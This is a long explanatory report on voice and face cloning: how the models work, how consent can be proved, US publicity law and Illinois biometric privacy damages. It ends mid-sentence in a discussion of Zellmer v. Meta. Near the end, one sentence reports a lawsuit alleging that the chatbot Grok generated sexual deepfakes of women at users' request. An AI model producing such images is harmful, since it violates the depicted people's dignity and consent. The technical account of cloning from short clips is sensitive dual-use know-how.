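# Proof of Consent and Release Controls for Models That Clone Voices and Faces

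## How voice and face cloning works, and what proof of consent has to show

Voice cloning uses software to generate new speech that sounds like a particular person, and face cloning uses it to generate photographs and video that look like them. That person is the subject, and the synthetic voice or face is a clone if people would recognise it as the subject's. A few seconds of audio or one clear photograph is now enough, so anyone who has the recording or photograph can make a clone without the subject taking part. People use clones to narrate audiobooks, dub videos and give a voice back to patients who have lost theirs, but also for fraud, political deception and sexual images of people who never agreed to them. A consent check is any step that a cloning service requires to show that the subject agreed. What such a check can establish depends a good deal on how the cloning works.

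### From a short clip to new speech

A text-to-speech model turns written words into audio. It learns how speech differs from one person to the next by training on recordings of many speakers (6.1 million hours of speech for ZONOS3-Mini, a compact model from Zyphra). It can then produce a voice that was not in its training data if the user supplies something that specifies the voice, which in many current systems is a list of numbers.

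In the system described in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026), a separate neural network called the speaker encoder turns the reference clip into a list of 192 numbers, the speaker embedding. Individual numbers may not correspond to anything nameable, such as pitch, but training pushes the encoder to produce similar lists for two recordings of one person and dissimilar lists for two different people. The embedding takes up one position in the sequence the model processes, along with the text. The model then generates the audio, predicting each frame from what came before. Each second of audio has fifteen frames.

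A further step strengthens the likeness. The software computes each prediction twice, once with the embedding ($\ell_c$) and once without it ($\ell_u$), and then uses

$$\ell_u + S(\ell_c - \ell_u)$$

With $S = 1$ this is the prediction with the embedding. The default of 1.5 pushes the output 50% further in the direction that separates this speaker from a generic one. This doesn't depend on the text the user types, so a clip of someone reading a recipe works as well as any other.

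The *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that the embedding in Zyphra's previous model, a list of 2,048 numbers, captured background noise, the words of the clip and the placement of pauses as well as the speaker's identity. Other systems skip the embedding and treat the clip as the opening of a recording that the model has to continue, which requires a transcript of the clip. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) traces this method to an earlier model, VALL-E. Neither approach involves training the model on the subject.

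Estimates of how much audio the software needs vary by system, but all are small. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) gives a figure of 15 seconds for Voice Engine, a model previewed to a few partners in 2024. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), which adds cloning to a model that generates picture and sound together, resemblance to the speaker rose until the clip reached about four seconds and hardly at all after that. In the Turkish system described in *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), resemblance kept improving for longer, from a similarity score of 0.56 with five seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, but the speech broke down with a minute or more. A voicemail greeting falls within these ranges, so having a usable recording is not evidence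 of permission.

Alania-2 also offers a slower method, which its developers call a professional clone. The customer uploads one to five minutes of speech, and about two minutes of training fits a small add-on file to that voice. The technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the model's own parameters and trains only a small set of extra ones. Across four speakers, the add-on raised average similarity from 0.65 to 0.77. Saygili and colleagues require live proof of consent only for professional clones, because these reproduce the voice closely. An instant clone, made from a short clip, requires only an attestation, the user's statement that the speaker agreed. This distinction looks weak because the instant clone already scores 0.65, and the developers list live verification for instant clones among their next steps.

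A third approach needs no recording. In *TTSonic* (2026), the user writes a description of a voice, a language model encodes it, and a generator produces a matching speaker embedding. The rest of the system runs as it would for a clone. Because the generator starts from random noise, one description yields many plausible voices. Alania-2's two built-in voices came from descriptions like this, so there is no one to ask for consent. The line between designing and cloning a voice is less clear in ZONOS3-Mini, which designs voices by shifting an existing embedding along directions for age, gender or vocal texture. If that embedding came from a real person, the result is still a clone as long as people would recognise that person in it.

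### Faces

Image models copy faces in two comparable ways, which *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) calls training-free and training-based. In the training-free method, the user supplies one or more photographs with the instruction. An encoder extracts the features of the face, and those features guide the image much as a speaker embedding guides speech. Several leading hosted image models, including GPT-Image-2, now accept a reference photograph directly, according to the comparison in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026).

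In the training-based case, the user trains a LoRA file on one person and can reuse it indefinitely. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that this takes as few as 20 images, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes. The paper counts almost 35,000 downloadable files of this general kind, nearly all on the model-sharing site Civitai, with close to 15 million downloads in total. Of the roughly 2,000 files examined closely, 96% depicted women, and nothing suggested that any of the subjects had consented. The file matters for consent because deleting the photographs does not affect copies of the file on other people's computers.

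### Speaker matching

The kind of embedding that steers a clone can also help check one. Speaker-matching software scores whether two recordings come from the same person by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the encoder puts out two numbers instead of 192. A customer uploads recordings of the subject, and the encoder gives (3, 4). Someone then reads a sentence into a microphone, and the encoder gives (4, 3). The usual score is the cosine similarity, which Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, apply to pairs of recordings. For two lists $a$ and $b$ it is

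$$c = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products: 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists. Each has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Identical lists would score 1. If a different person reads the sentence and the encoder gives (−3, 4), the products add up to 7 and the score is 7/25, or 0.28.

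The developer must choose a threshold score for accepting a speaker. Alania-2 uses 0.45, which would accept the first reader here and reject the second. In a live trial of the real system, a different speaker scored 0.20. Raising the threshold rejects more genuine subjects, such as those with a cold or a poor microphone, and lowering it accepts more strangers. The same threshold cannot be reused in other software because each encoder spreads speakers out differently.

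Speaker matching measures how alike two recordings sound to an encoder, and a good clone is built to sound like its subject. Clark and colleagues measured how closely ZONOS3-Mini's clones resembled the reference clip, then did the same for a second, genuine recording of the same speaker. On a scale where 100 is identical, the clones averaged 81.2 and the genuine recordings 73.8. The clones scored higher overall because of clean, read speech. On rougher recordings from everyday settings, the genuine ones scored slightly higher, 79.3 to 77.3. Zyphra also used this scoring model for a small part of the reward in the last stage of training, which slightly inflates the clones' scores, though they averaged 79.8 even before that stage. A high score therefore cannot distinguish the subject from a clone, and a service that relies on matching needs other evidence that a live person spoke.

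Human listeners judge voice matches differently from software. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 people on pairs of recordings involving 100 public figures. Listeners identified the two voices as the same person 69% of the time when both recordings were genuine and from one speaker, and 59% of the time when one was genuine and the other was a clone. So they often missed real matches, and they rejected clones only somewhat more often. "Recognisable as the subject" is therefore a matter of degree, and software and a jury could well disagree about it.

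An embedding that can pick out a speaker is also a voiceprint, a set of voice measurements that can identify a person. It can be very small, and in text form it is easy to store, copy and leak. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over Google's use of broadcasters' voices, quotes the company's documentation, which describes the "voice cloning key" in one of its products as "a text-string representation of your voice data".

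### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish the two by who controls their use, since the developer mediates every interaction with a hosted model but has no oversight of a downloaded one.

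Whether a model is hosted or open-weight determines where a consent check can sit. The operator of a hosted service can place the check between the user and the model. The developer of an open-weight model can ship a check with it, but the person running the software can delete it. ElevenLabs v4, Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 and Alania-2 are hosted, and Alania-2's developers have kept its weights private. ZONOS3-Mini is open-weight and generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone. Its smallest tested version takes up 0.66 GB.

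Good voice cloning is available even if the hosted models are withheld. On clean recordings in four languages, Clark and colleagues scored likeness to the speaker at 83.1 for ZONOS3-Mini, whose weights are published, compared with 85.0 for Cartesia and 82.9 for ElevenLabs, which are hosted services. On rough recordings, the hosted services were more intelligible, with about three words in a hundred wrong, compared with five for ZONOS3-Mini.

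### Identity, intent and scope

Proof of consent has to show that the person agreeing is the person in the recording (identity), that they knew what they were agreeing to (intent), and that the agreement covers this particular use (scope). Proof can meet any two of these requirements and fail the third.

An attestation is weak evidence of identity because it records only that the user ticked a box, which a fraudster will also do. A consent recording, in which the subject agrees aloud, is better evidence, particularly if speaker matching ties it to the voice in the uploaded clips. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from the open-model host Hugging Face, proposes a version called a voice consent gate. In the company's demonstration, the cloning model starts only after the speaker reads a newly generated consent sentence aloud. Hugging Face concedes that a person could produce the sentence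 with another text-to-speech tool, and the demonstration does not compare voices.

A recording can match a speaker's voice perfectly without showing that the speaker agreed to cloning. In one anecdote, a reader commenting under the Hugging Face post described several requests from near-strangers for seemingly random recordings of the reader's voice. A recording obtained that way would be genuine and would pass any speaker matching, even though the speaker had no idea what it was for. The consent gate closes much of this gap by having the speaker read a sentence that explicitly agrees to voice cloning and names the model, which is hard to do by accident.

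The scope of consent is the part people most often assume. Someone who records a podcast or donates speech to a research corpus has not necessarily agreed to be cloned. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a study that generated cloned speech from existing research recordings, states that dataset and copyright licences "do not themselves constitute consent for voice cloning". The study had no specific consent from the speakers, so it limited the synthetic audio to approved non-commercial research. A licence to play a recording covers the words the speaker chose to say, but a clone can be made to say other words. Even a well-made consent statement can leave scope open. According to the Loevy & Loevy complaint, the statement Google requires for its custom voices has the speaker affirm that they own the voice and agree to a synthetic model of it. As quoted in the complaint, the statement sets no limit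 on what the model may then be made to say.

### A robocall and a patient

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received an automated call that imitated President Biden's voice. The call, which Biden had not authorised, told Democrats to save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, describes how it was made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, including Biden's catchword "malarkey", and emailed it to an acquaintance at 8:57 one morning. The acquaintance used ElevenLabs software to make two versions and sent them back at 10:13. The job cost $150. By the following evening a calling company had placed 9,581 calls, which displayed the phone number of a local Democrat's household.

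No effective check stood in the way of the cloning in this case. There was no proof of identity, intent or scope, and the speaker took no part. A service that required a live reading by the speaker would have stopped this attempt, whereas the person cloning the voice could have clicked through an attestation. Punishment afterwards has achieved little. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the misleading caller ID, not for the cloning. A jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. In November 2025 a federal court ordered him to pay three voters $22,500, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he would pay neither that nor the fine.

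A ban on voice cloning would solve these problems, but it would hurt people like a young patient whom OpenAI describes in its account of Voice Engine. She had lost her fluent speech to a vascular brain tumour, and doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute restored her voice using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project.

Her case is also awkward for a strict check. She made the recording before her illness and for another purpose, so it doesn't show that she consented to cloning. A rule that the subject must read a new sentence aloud, in a voice that matches the old recordings, could exclude the patients who have the most to gain. Her doctors knew who she was and could ask her or her parents directly. An online service that receives only an uploaded file can't do that, so it would need another way to confirm her consent than the check that stops Kramer.

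## When copying a voice or face needs permission: the right of publicity

Before a service decides how to confirm a subject's consent, it needs to know when the law requires it. In the United States, that mostly depends on the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their identity. Copyright offers little protection because it covers a particular recording, not the voice in it. Someone who imitates a recorded performance exactly, without copying the recording, does not infringe the recording's copyright. Much of the law on voices comes from cases about human impersonators in 1980s commercials, and courts are now applying it to software.

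### What a claimant must prove

The details differ between states, but a claimant generally has to show that the defendant used their identity commercially without their agreement. In New York, Section 50 of the Civil Rights Law forbids using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade "without having first obtained the written consent of such person". Section 51 lets that person sue. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) breaks the claim into four elements: a use of the person's name, picture or voice, within New York, for advertising or trade, without written consent.

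"Use" covers more than a photograph or a recording. In a California case from 1974, a cigarette commercial showed the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher in his car. The advertiser had changed the car's number and added a spoiler, and his features were not visible, but some viewers recognised the car and assumed he was endorsing the brand. The court held that this could violate his rights. New York courts have accepted cartoons and part-drawn composites as portraits if people can recognise the subject. In 2018 the state's highest court held that a computer-generated figure can also be a portrait, so a face is not exempt just because it is synthetic.

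The right varies because it is state law. Congress has not created a federal version, although the NO FAKES bill would do so for digital replicas. California has both a statute, section 3344 of its Civil Code, and a separate right developed by judges. New York judges never recognised such a right, so the legislature passed sections 50 and 51, and claimants there can rely only on the statute. New York courts read it narrowly, and a claim expires one year after the first publication, even if the person has not yet found out. Other states have gone further, including Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act deals with voice cloning directly.

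A national service can't simply follow the most lenient state's law. In Lovo, Judge Oetken found enough at an early stage of the case for New York law to apply, because the company had subscribers in New York and had not excluded the state from its online marketing.

### Two singers who did not do commercials

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made nineteen television commercials with popular songs from the seventies. It tried to hire the original singers and used sound-alikes in the ten commercials where it failed. Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down when he learned the job was a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. People who knew Midler, and friends of Hedwig, thought they were hearing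 Midler. The agency had a licence for the song and did not use Midler's name or picture.

Midler lost in the trial court and won on appeal. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Judge John Noonan (1988) held that she had no claim under section 3344, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's and "likeness" in the statute meant a visual image. He found that she did have a claim under the judge-made right. The agency's great effort to get a voice like Midler's showed that the voice had value, and "to impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity". The holding covers only the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Noonan expressly declined to hold that every imitation in an advertisement is unlawful. Midler later won $400,000, according to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*, a course page on sound-alike cases.

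Voice cloning complicates the point about section 3344. Noonan could say that the advertisers had used Hedwig's own voice, but a clone computed from Midler's recordings involves no second singer. A claimant could argue that the clone is Midler's own voice and that the statute covers it, while a defendant could reply that it is just a better imitation. The Midler decision leaves that question open.

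The defendants in the second case knew about the first. Tracy-Locke, an agency working for Frito-Lay, based a radio commercial for Doritos on "Step Right Up", a Tom Waits song that parodies advertising. Waits publicly refused to do commercials. The agency auditioned Stephen Carter, a musician who had spent over ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits. The commercial's musical director told Carter that he probably wouldn't get the job because he sounded so much like Waits that it could cause legal trouble. The agency hired him anyway. At the recording session, the agency's producer was worried about the legal risk and asked Carter to tone down the imitation, but Frito-Lay and the creative team disliked the result. The producer also recorded another singer as a precaution. On the day of release, an agency executive spoke to a lawyer by phone for ten minutes, but described only the feeling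 of the music, not the voice. Frito-Lay heard both versions and chose Carter's after the agency promised to cover the cost of any lawsuit.

The commercial ran on more than 250 radio stations in 1988, and a jury found for Waits in 1990. The appeal let Judge Robert Boochever (1992), in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, spell out the conditions:

- A voice is distinctive if it differs from other singers' voices and has qualities that identify it with one singer.
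- It is widely known if many people know it across a relatively large area. Superstardom is not necessary, and a lesser degree of fame reduces the damages instead of defeating the claim.
- The imitation must be good enough that people familiar with the voice believe the singer performed it. It isn't enough that they are reminded of the singer, and copying a style is lawful.

Carter met the last of these conditions. A modern clone often would too, since Tang and Groh's listeners accepted clones only somewhat less often than genuine recordings.

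The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation for the use of his voice: $100,000 for what his services would have cost, $200,000 for distress and $75,000 for harm to his reputation and future earnings from publicity. It added $2 million in punitive damages, of which the agency owed three-quarters. It also awarded $100,000 for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, but the appeal court removed that award because it duplicated the other damages. The punitive award stood because the defendants knew of the Midler decision and of Waits's policy and took a calculated risk. The remaining damages were more than twenty times what his services would have cost, though he might not have agreed to provide them.

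### People who are not famous

Most people whose voices someone might clone are not professional singers. The Midler claim fails for them because their voices aren't widely known, and often also because the person cloning them isn't selling anything. According to McPherson LLP's *Voice Misappropriation in California*, even a celebrity can lose if the voice is not a sufficient part of their identity.

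Suppose someone clones a schoolteacher's voice from her podcast. If the clone is used to advertise mattresses in New York, section 50 applies, because it protects "any living person", famous or not. In California she would have to rely on section 3344, which has no fame requirement either, and persuade a court that a clone counts as her voice. Section 3344 sets a minimum award of $750, which would not pay for much of a lawyer's time. If someone instead uses the clone to phone her father and ask for money, neither state's right of publicity would help much, because the call does not advertise or sell anything. Fraud laws apply, but they target the caller, not anyone who supplied the voice.

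The New Hampshire robocall has the same problem. President Biden's voice is widely known, but the call promoted no product, and Kramer was not using the voice commercially in any ordinary sense. Judges and legislators built the right of publicity around advertising, so many of the worst uses of cloning fall outside it.

### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York, and Lovo is a company that sells text-to-speech subscriptions. According to the actors, Lovo obtained their recordings through Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, using accounts that did not name the company. In autumn 2019 one account told Sage that she was recording test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. She received $400. In 2020 another account hired Lehrman to make recordings for "research purposes only". He asked for a guarantee that nobody would use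 the scripts for anything else, got one, and delivered the recordings for $1,200.

In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast episode whose synthetic narrator sounded like Lehrman. They traced the voice to Lovo, which was offering it to subscribers as "Kyle Snow", and found a clone of Sage called "Sally Coleman". Their complaint alleges that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice. Lovo replied to their lawyers that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings and that its use was "fully permissioned". It also said that the voices had sold poorly and that it had removed them. The actors dispute that Lovo removed the voices, and they sued in May 2024.

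In July 2025, Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint is true and asks whether it describes a legal wrong, so the ruling does not establish the facts.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Continues | "Voice" covers a recognisable clone |
| Breach of contract | Continues | The Fiverr messages plausibly limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
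| State consumer protection law | Continues | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it allegedly lacked |
| Copyright in Sage's recording | Continues | Lovo allegedly played part of the actual recording in promotional material |
| Copyright, for training the model | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The complaint did not explain how training works |
| Copyright, for the clones' speech | Dismissed | New sounds that imitate a recording do not infringe |
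| Lanham Act | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product, not a brand, and the advertising was not false in the sense the Act requires |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and alleged no recoverable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces them |

Lovo's main argument on sections 50 and 51 was that living people had no protection against digital replicas, because New York had added a section in 2021 covering replicas of dead people. Oetken rejected this because New York courts already treated computer-generated images of living people as covered, so the legislature had no need to say so again. He also saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "picture". Giving the clones invented names did not help Lovo either.

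The one-year time limit was a harder problem for the actors, because Lovo had publicised the voices well before May 2023. But New York law restarts the limit when a defendant republishes the material. Lovo's software kept generating new speech in the actors' voices, and Oetken found it plausible that this counted as republication. If other courts agree, people who discover a clone late will have a much better chance of suing in time, as long as the service is still producing it.

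The Lanham Act claim failed, although Waits had won a similar one. Waits's voice made people think he endorsed Doritos, whereas Lehrman and Sage sell narration, so their voices are mainly what the customer is buying. Oetken worried that protecting a voice as a trademark would let an actor sue a newcomer who happened to sound similar, since trademark law does not require intent.

The actors then filed a new version of their claim about training. Lovo asked the judge to reject that version too in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), and filed its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) on 31 October. The motion appears to still be pending. Under Oetken's order, Lovo does not have to answer the surviving claims until 14 days after he decides the motion, so the court has hardly begun to consider whether Lovo broke New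 York law.

### David Greene and a voice in NotebookLM

David Greene, who used to host a programme on NPR, the US public radio network, alleges in a suit against Google that the male host's voice in NotebookLM is based on his. NotebookLM can turn a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation between synthetic hosts. Lovo admitted where its voices came from, but Google has said that it based this voice on a professional actor whom it hired and paid.

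*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported on 29 October that a judge had overruled Google's demurrer, California's equivalent of the motion that Lovo made. The ruling lets Greene try to prove his claims but does not establish that the voice is his.

Greene will probably find it hardest to show deliberate imitation. Midler and Waits could both point to a singer whom the agency had chosen for sounding like them, and at Midler's trial company officials conceded that they had told Hedwig to imitate her, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). If Greene found emails asking for a voice like his, or his broadcasts among the recordings that Google used to build the host, his position would be similar. Without such evidence he has only a resemblance, which could be a coincidence. Speaker matching wouldn't resolve this, because a high score doesn't show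 why two voices are similar. I would guess that the Midler ruling extends to broadcasters, because Noonan's reasoning began with how we recognise a friend on the phone, but he mentioned only singers in his holding.

### News, parody and transformation

Not every use of someone's identity needs permission, because the First Amendment protects speech about real people. Under Noonan's test, the law generally allows a use whose purpose is informative or cultural, but not one that "merely exploits the individual portrayed". New York courts similarly do not apply sections 50 and 51 to newsworthy uses or matters of public interest. A documentary maker who clones a dead senator's voice to read his published letters, and clearly labels it, would have a good argument for not needing permission. But news uses are not always protected. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not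 protect a television station that broadcast an entertainer's performance on the news without his consent.

Parody gets more protection when it is the point of the work than when it helps to sell something else. Samsung once advertised video recorders with a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery, chosen to resemble Vanna White, the hostess of a television game show. Samsung argued that the advertisement was a parody, but the appeal court rejected this defence because the joke served to sell Samsung's products. A jury later awarded White $403,000.

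California also has a transformative use defence, which protects a work that adds enough creative expression to be more than a likeness of the person. In 2001 the state's Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with faithful drawings of the Three Stooges. In 2003 it ruled for a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villains who were half worm. A cloned voice is meant to be faithful, like the drawings, but someone could use it in a sketch as inventive as the comic. A court has to judge the defence on the finished work, which a cloning service usually hasn't seen when the user uploads a clip.

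Because of these defences, a service that demands consent for every clone is stricter than the right of publicity and will turn away satirists who have no legal duty to ask permission. A service may reasonably choose this stricter policy anyway, because it can't tell a satirist from a fraudster at upload.

### Asking first or paying later

Section 50 requires a developer to get written consent before the use, but in practice nobody checks for it. To enforce the requirement, a subject has to discover the clone, find a lawyer and sue, which is slow. Lehrman and Sage made their recordings in 2019 and 2020, discovered the clones in 2023 and were still arguing over the pleadings in late 2025. In Waits's case, four years passed between the broadcast and the appeal ruling. A court can also order a defendant to stop, but only after the subject has discovered the clone.

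The threat of a lawsuit encourages developers to check for consent more strongly in some states than in others. Knowledge is not one of the four elements of a New York claim, so a developer that relied on a customer's false attestation could still lose, which is a good reason to get real proof, although section 51 reserves punitive damages for knowing use. The Midler claim requires deliberate imitation, and in Waits, the evidence that cost Tracy-Locke $1.5 million in punitive damages consisted largely of its own staff's warnings. A cautious company would respond to Waits by getting permission or using the other singer, but a cynical one might conclude that it is safer not to find out whose voice a customer has uploaded.

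The consumer protection claim in Lovo may do more to encourage checks than either. Lovo told subscribers that they were getting full commercial rights. Oetken held that this was misleading if the actors had not consented, because subscribers who used the clones could themselves be liable under sections 50 and 51. Any service that sells ready-made voices with commercial rights makes a similar promise, and it can only be sure the promise is true if it has the consents on file. For New York, those consents should be in writing. A consent recording may not be enough by itself, even if it is convincing evidence that the subject agreed.

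It is less settled whether the right applies to companies that make cloning tools. Midler and Waits sued the advertisers and their agencies, not the singers who imitated them. Lovo does make a tool, but it was unusually exposed because it chose the two voices, named them, advertised with them and sold them. Oetken emphasised that it had resold the actors' voices to customers. When the customer supplies the clip, the person whose voice is cloned could argue that the service charges money for speech in their voice, which looks like trade. The service would answer that the customer chose the voice and that the service never used it to promote the product. The Lovo ruling offers some support for each argument but does not decide between them.

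The developer of an open-weight model is even further removed, because publishing software that can clone anyone is hard to describe as using one particular person's voice, unless the release includes a voice or demonstration made from that person. The person whose voice was cloned is then left with a claim against whoever ran the model, if that user can be found.

Several pending suits may push the law towards holding toolmakers liable. In September 2026 the musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery brought a proposed class action against Suno, the maker of an AI music generator. Houghton (2026), in *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it*, describes the suit as a new front because it concerns artists' identities as well as their songs. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over the use of their voices to develop AI systems, and both companies have asked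 judges to dismiss the cases, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The nearest equivalent for faces is a proposed class action by women against Elon Musk's AI company over sexual deepfakes of them that its chatbot, Grok, generated at users' request. A federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported.

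## Biometric privacy law and the voiceprints that a consent check creates

The right of publicity mostly concerns how people use a clone. Biometric privacy law applies earlier, when software measures a voice or a face, and can apply even if nobody makes a clone. This creates a problem for consent checks, because a service that compares a subject's consent recording with a customer's uploaded clip computes an embedding from each, and both embeddings may legally be voiceprints. In Illinois, a company generally needs a person's written permission before it collects a voiceprint.

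### What the Illinois statute requires

Most American lawsuits over voiceprints rely on the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), usually called BIPA. It protects "biometric identifiers", defined as retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. The definition expressly excludes photographs but doesn't mention voice recordings or explain what a voiceprint is, and courts are still deciding what counts as one.

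Government agencies, their contractors and many financial institutions are exempt. So is information that a health care provider captures from a patient or uses for treatment under the federal health privacy law. The health care exemption may cover doctors like those who restored the young patient's voice from her school video. No similar exemption covers online cloning services.

Before a company collects the identifier, section 15(b) requires it to tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier, for what specific purpose, and how long it will keep and use it, and then to get a written release. Since August 2024 the release can be an electronic signature, which the statute defines to include an "electronic sound" that a person adopts with the intent to sign a record. Under that definition, a subject who reads a consent sentence aloud may well have signed a release.

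The notice must be in writing and must cover the voiceprint matching. Google's consent statement for its custom voices, as quoted in Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Alphabet* (2026), does not mention comparing voiceprints or how long Google will keep them, so a company using similar wording would need to give those details on the screen beside it. Taft's *Amazon Alexa Users' BIPA Claims Barely Survive Motion to Dismiss* reports that Amazon argued users had given adequate consent while setting up Alexa's Voice ID. The judge called it a "close call" and let the claims proceed. Authorisation can also win a case outright, as it did for Meta in a California voiceprint suit in September 2026 (Kimery, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, 2026).

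BIPA also regulates what happens after collection:

- **Retention, 15(a).** The company must publish a schedule for destroying identifiers. It must destroy them once they have served their initial purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.
- **Profit, 15(c).** The company may not sell, lease, trade or "otherwise profit from" an identifier.
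- **Disclosure, 15(d).** The company needs the person's consent to pass an identifier on, unless the law requires the disclosure or it completes a financial transaction that the person requested.
- **Security, 15(e).** The company must protect identifiers with the care that is reasonable in its industry.

The retention rule is a poor fit for voice cloning because its three-year limit runs from the subject's last interaction with the service, and the subject is often not the customer. Suppose a voice actor records her consent for an audiobook publisher in 2026 and never contacts the service again. If the stored embedding is a voiceprint, the service has to destroy it by 2029, even if the publisher is still using the clone every week.

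The profit rule is stricter as written because it has no exception for consent. A marketplace that sells subjects' embeddings could break it even if every subject had signed a release. Google (2026), defending a suit by musicians over its music generator Lyria, argues that the rule applies to trade in the data itself, such as sales to data brokers, and not to products developed using the data. That reading would protect a hosted service that keeps the embeddings and sells only speech, but it would help less if the service gave customers the embedding file.

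### What a violation costs

Any person "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. The statute sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if those are higher, plus legal fees.

Two Illinois Supreme Court decisions increased companies' exposure to these damages. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother alleged that an amusement park had taken her fourteen-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without the required notice and release. The court held that she didn't need to show any other injury. A person could therefore sue a cloning service that took their voiceprint without notice and release, even if the consent check worked and protected them. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the court held that a new claim arises with every scan made without the required consent. White Castle's employees scanned their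 fingerprints to see their pay records, and the company estimated that its liability for about 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion.

The legislature responded in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, for which the person can recover at most once. The same rule applies to repeated disclosures to one recipient.

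In federal court in Illinois, the amendment applies to earlier conduct, at least in cases that were already pending when it took effect. The federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin decided three such cases together in *Clay v. Union Pacific* on 1 April 2026. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the court reasoned that the amendment changed the remedy but not the standards of liability. But Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2026), a law firm, points out that the ruling is a prediction of how the Illinois Supreme Court would decide the issue and does not bind state courts. Plaintiffs with old claims therefore have a reason to prefer state court. None of this affects a cloning service that opens today, because the amended text covers everything it does.

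If such a service matched the voices of 10,000 Illinois subjects without ever giving them written notice, it would owe $10 million for negligence or $50 million for recklessness, assuming one recovery per person. Other ways of counting recoveries would give larger totals.

| How the court counts | Negligent | Reckless or intentional |
|---|---|---|
| One recovery per subject | $10 million | $50 million |
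| Two per subject, if an uploaded clip and a live reading are different "methods of collection" | $20 million | $100 million |
| Five per subject, one for each of sections 15(a) to 15(e) | $50 million | $250 million |
| One per scan, with 20 scans per subject (the rule before the amendment) | $200 million | $1 billion |

Lawyers are already seeking the amount in the third row. In *Marin v. Meta Platforms* (2026), Loevy & Loevy seeks a separate recovery under each subsection, citing *Clay*. Smith, Gambrell & Russell also reads that ruling as allowing one recovery per person for each type of violation and each method. The second row is more speculative, because the amendment does not define a method. A judge could also award less than any of these sums, because under the statute a winning party "may" recover them, and the court in *Cothron* took this to make damages discretionary.

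Even when each person can recover only once, a company with many users can owe a lot of money. Apple faces a class action over face scans in the iPhone's Photos app, and in 2026 an appeals court refused to hear its challenge to the class certification. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports a possible liability of $32.5 billion, which equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

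### When a recording becomes a voiceprint

Courts agree that a recording is not by itself a voiceprint, but they have had trouble saying what else is required. If every recording were a voiceprint, anyone in Illinois with a voicemail service would need written releases from their callers.

The leading case on faces is *Zellmer v. Meta*, decided under Illinois law by a federal appeals court in California in 2024. Facebook's software had turned faces in users' photographs into "face signatures", strings of numbers that each represented one image of a face. Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but his friends had uploaded pictures of him. The court held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, and that these face signatures could not identify him. It also held that people who have never dealt with a company can sue it under BIPA, because section 15(b) protects "a person's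 or a customer's" identifiers. The trial judge had ruled otherwise.

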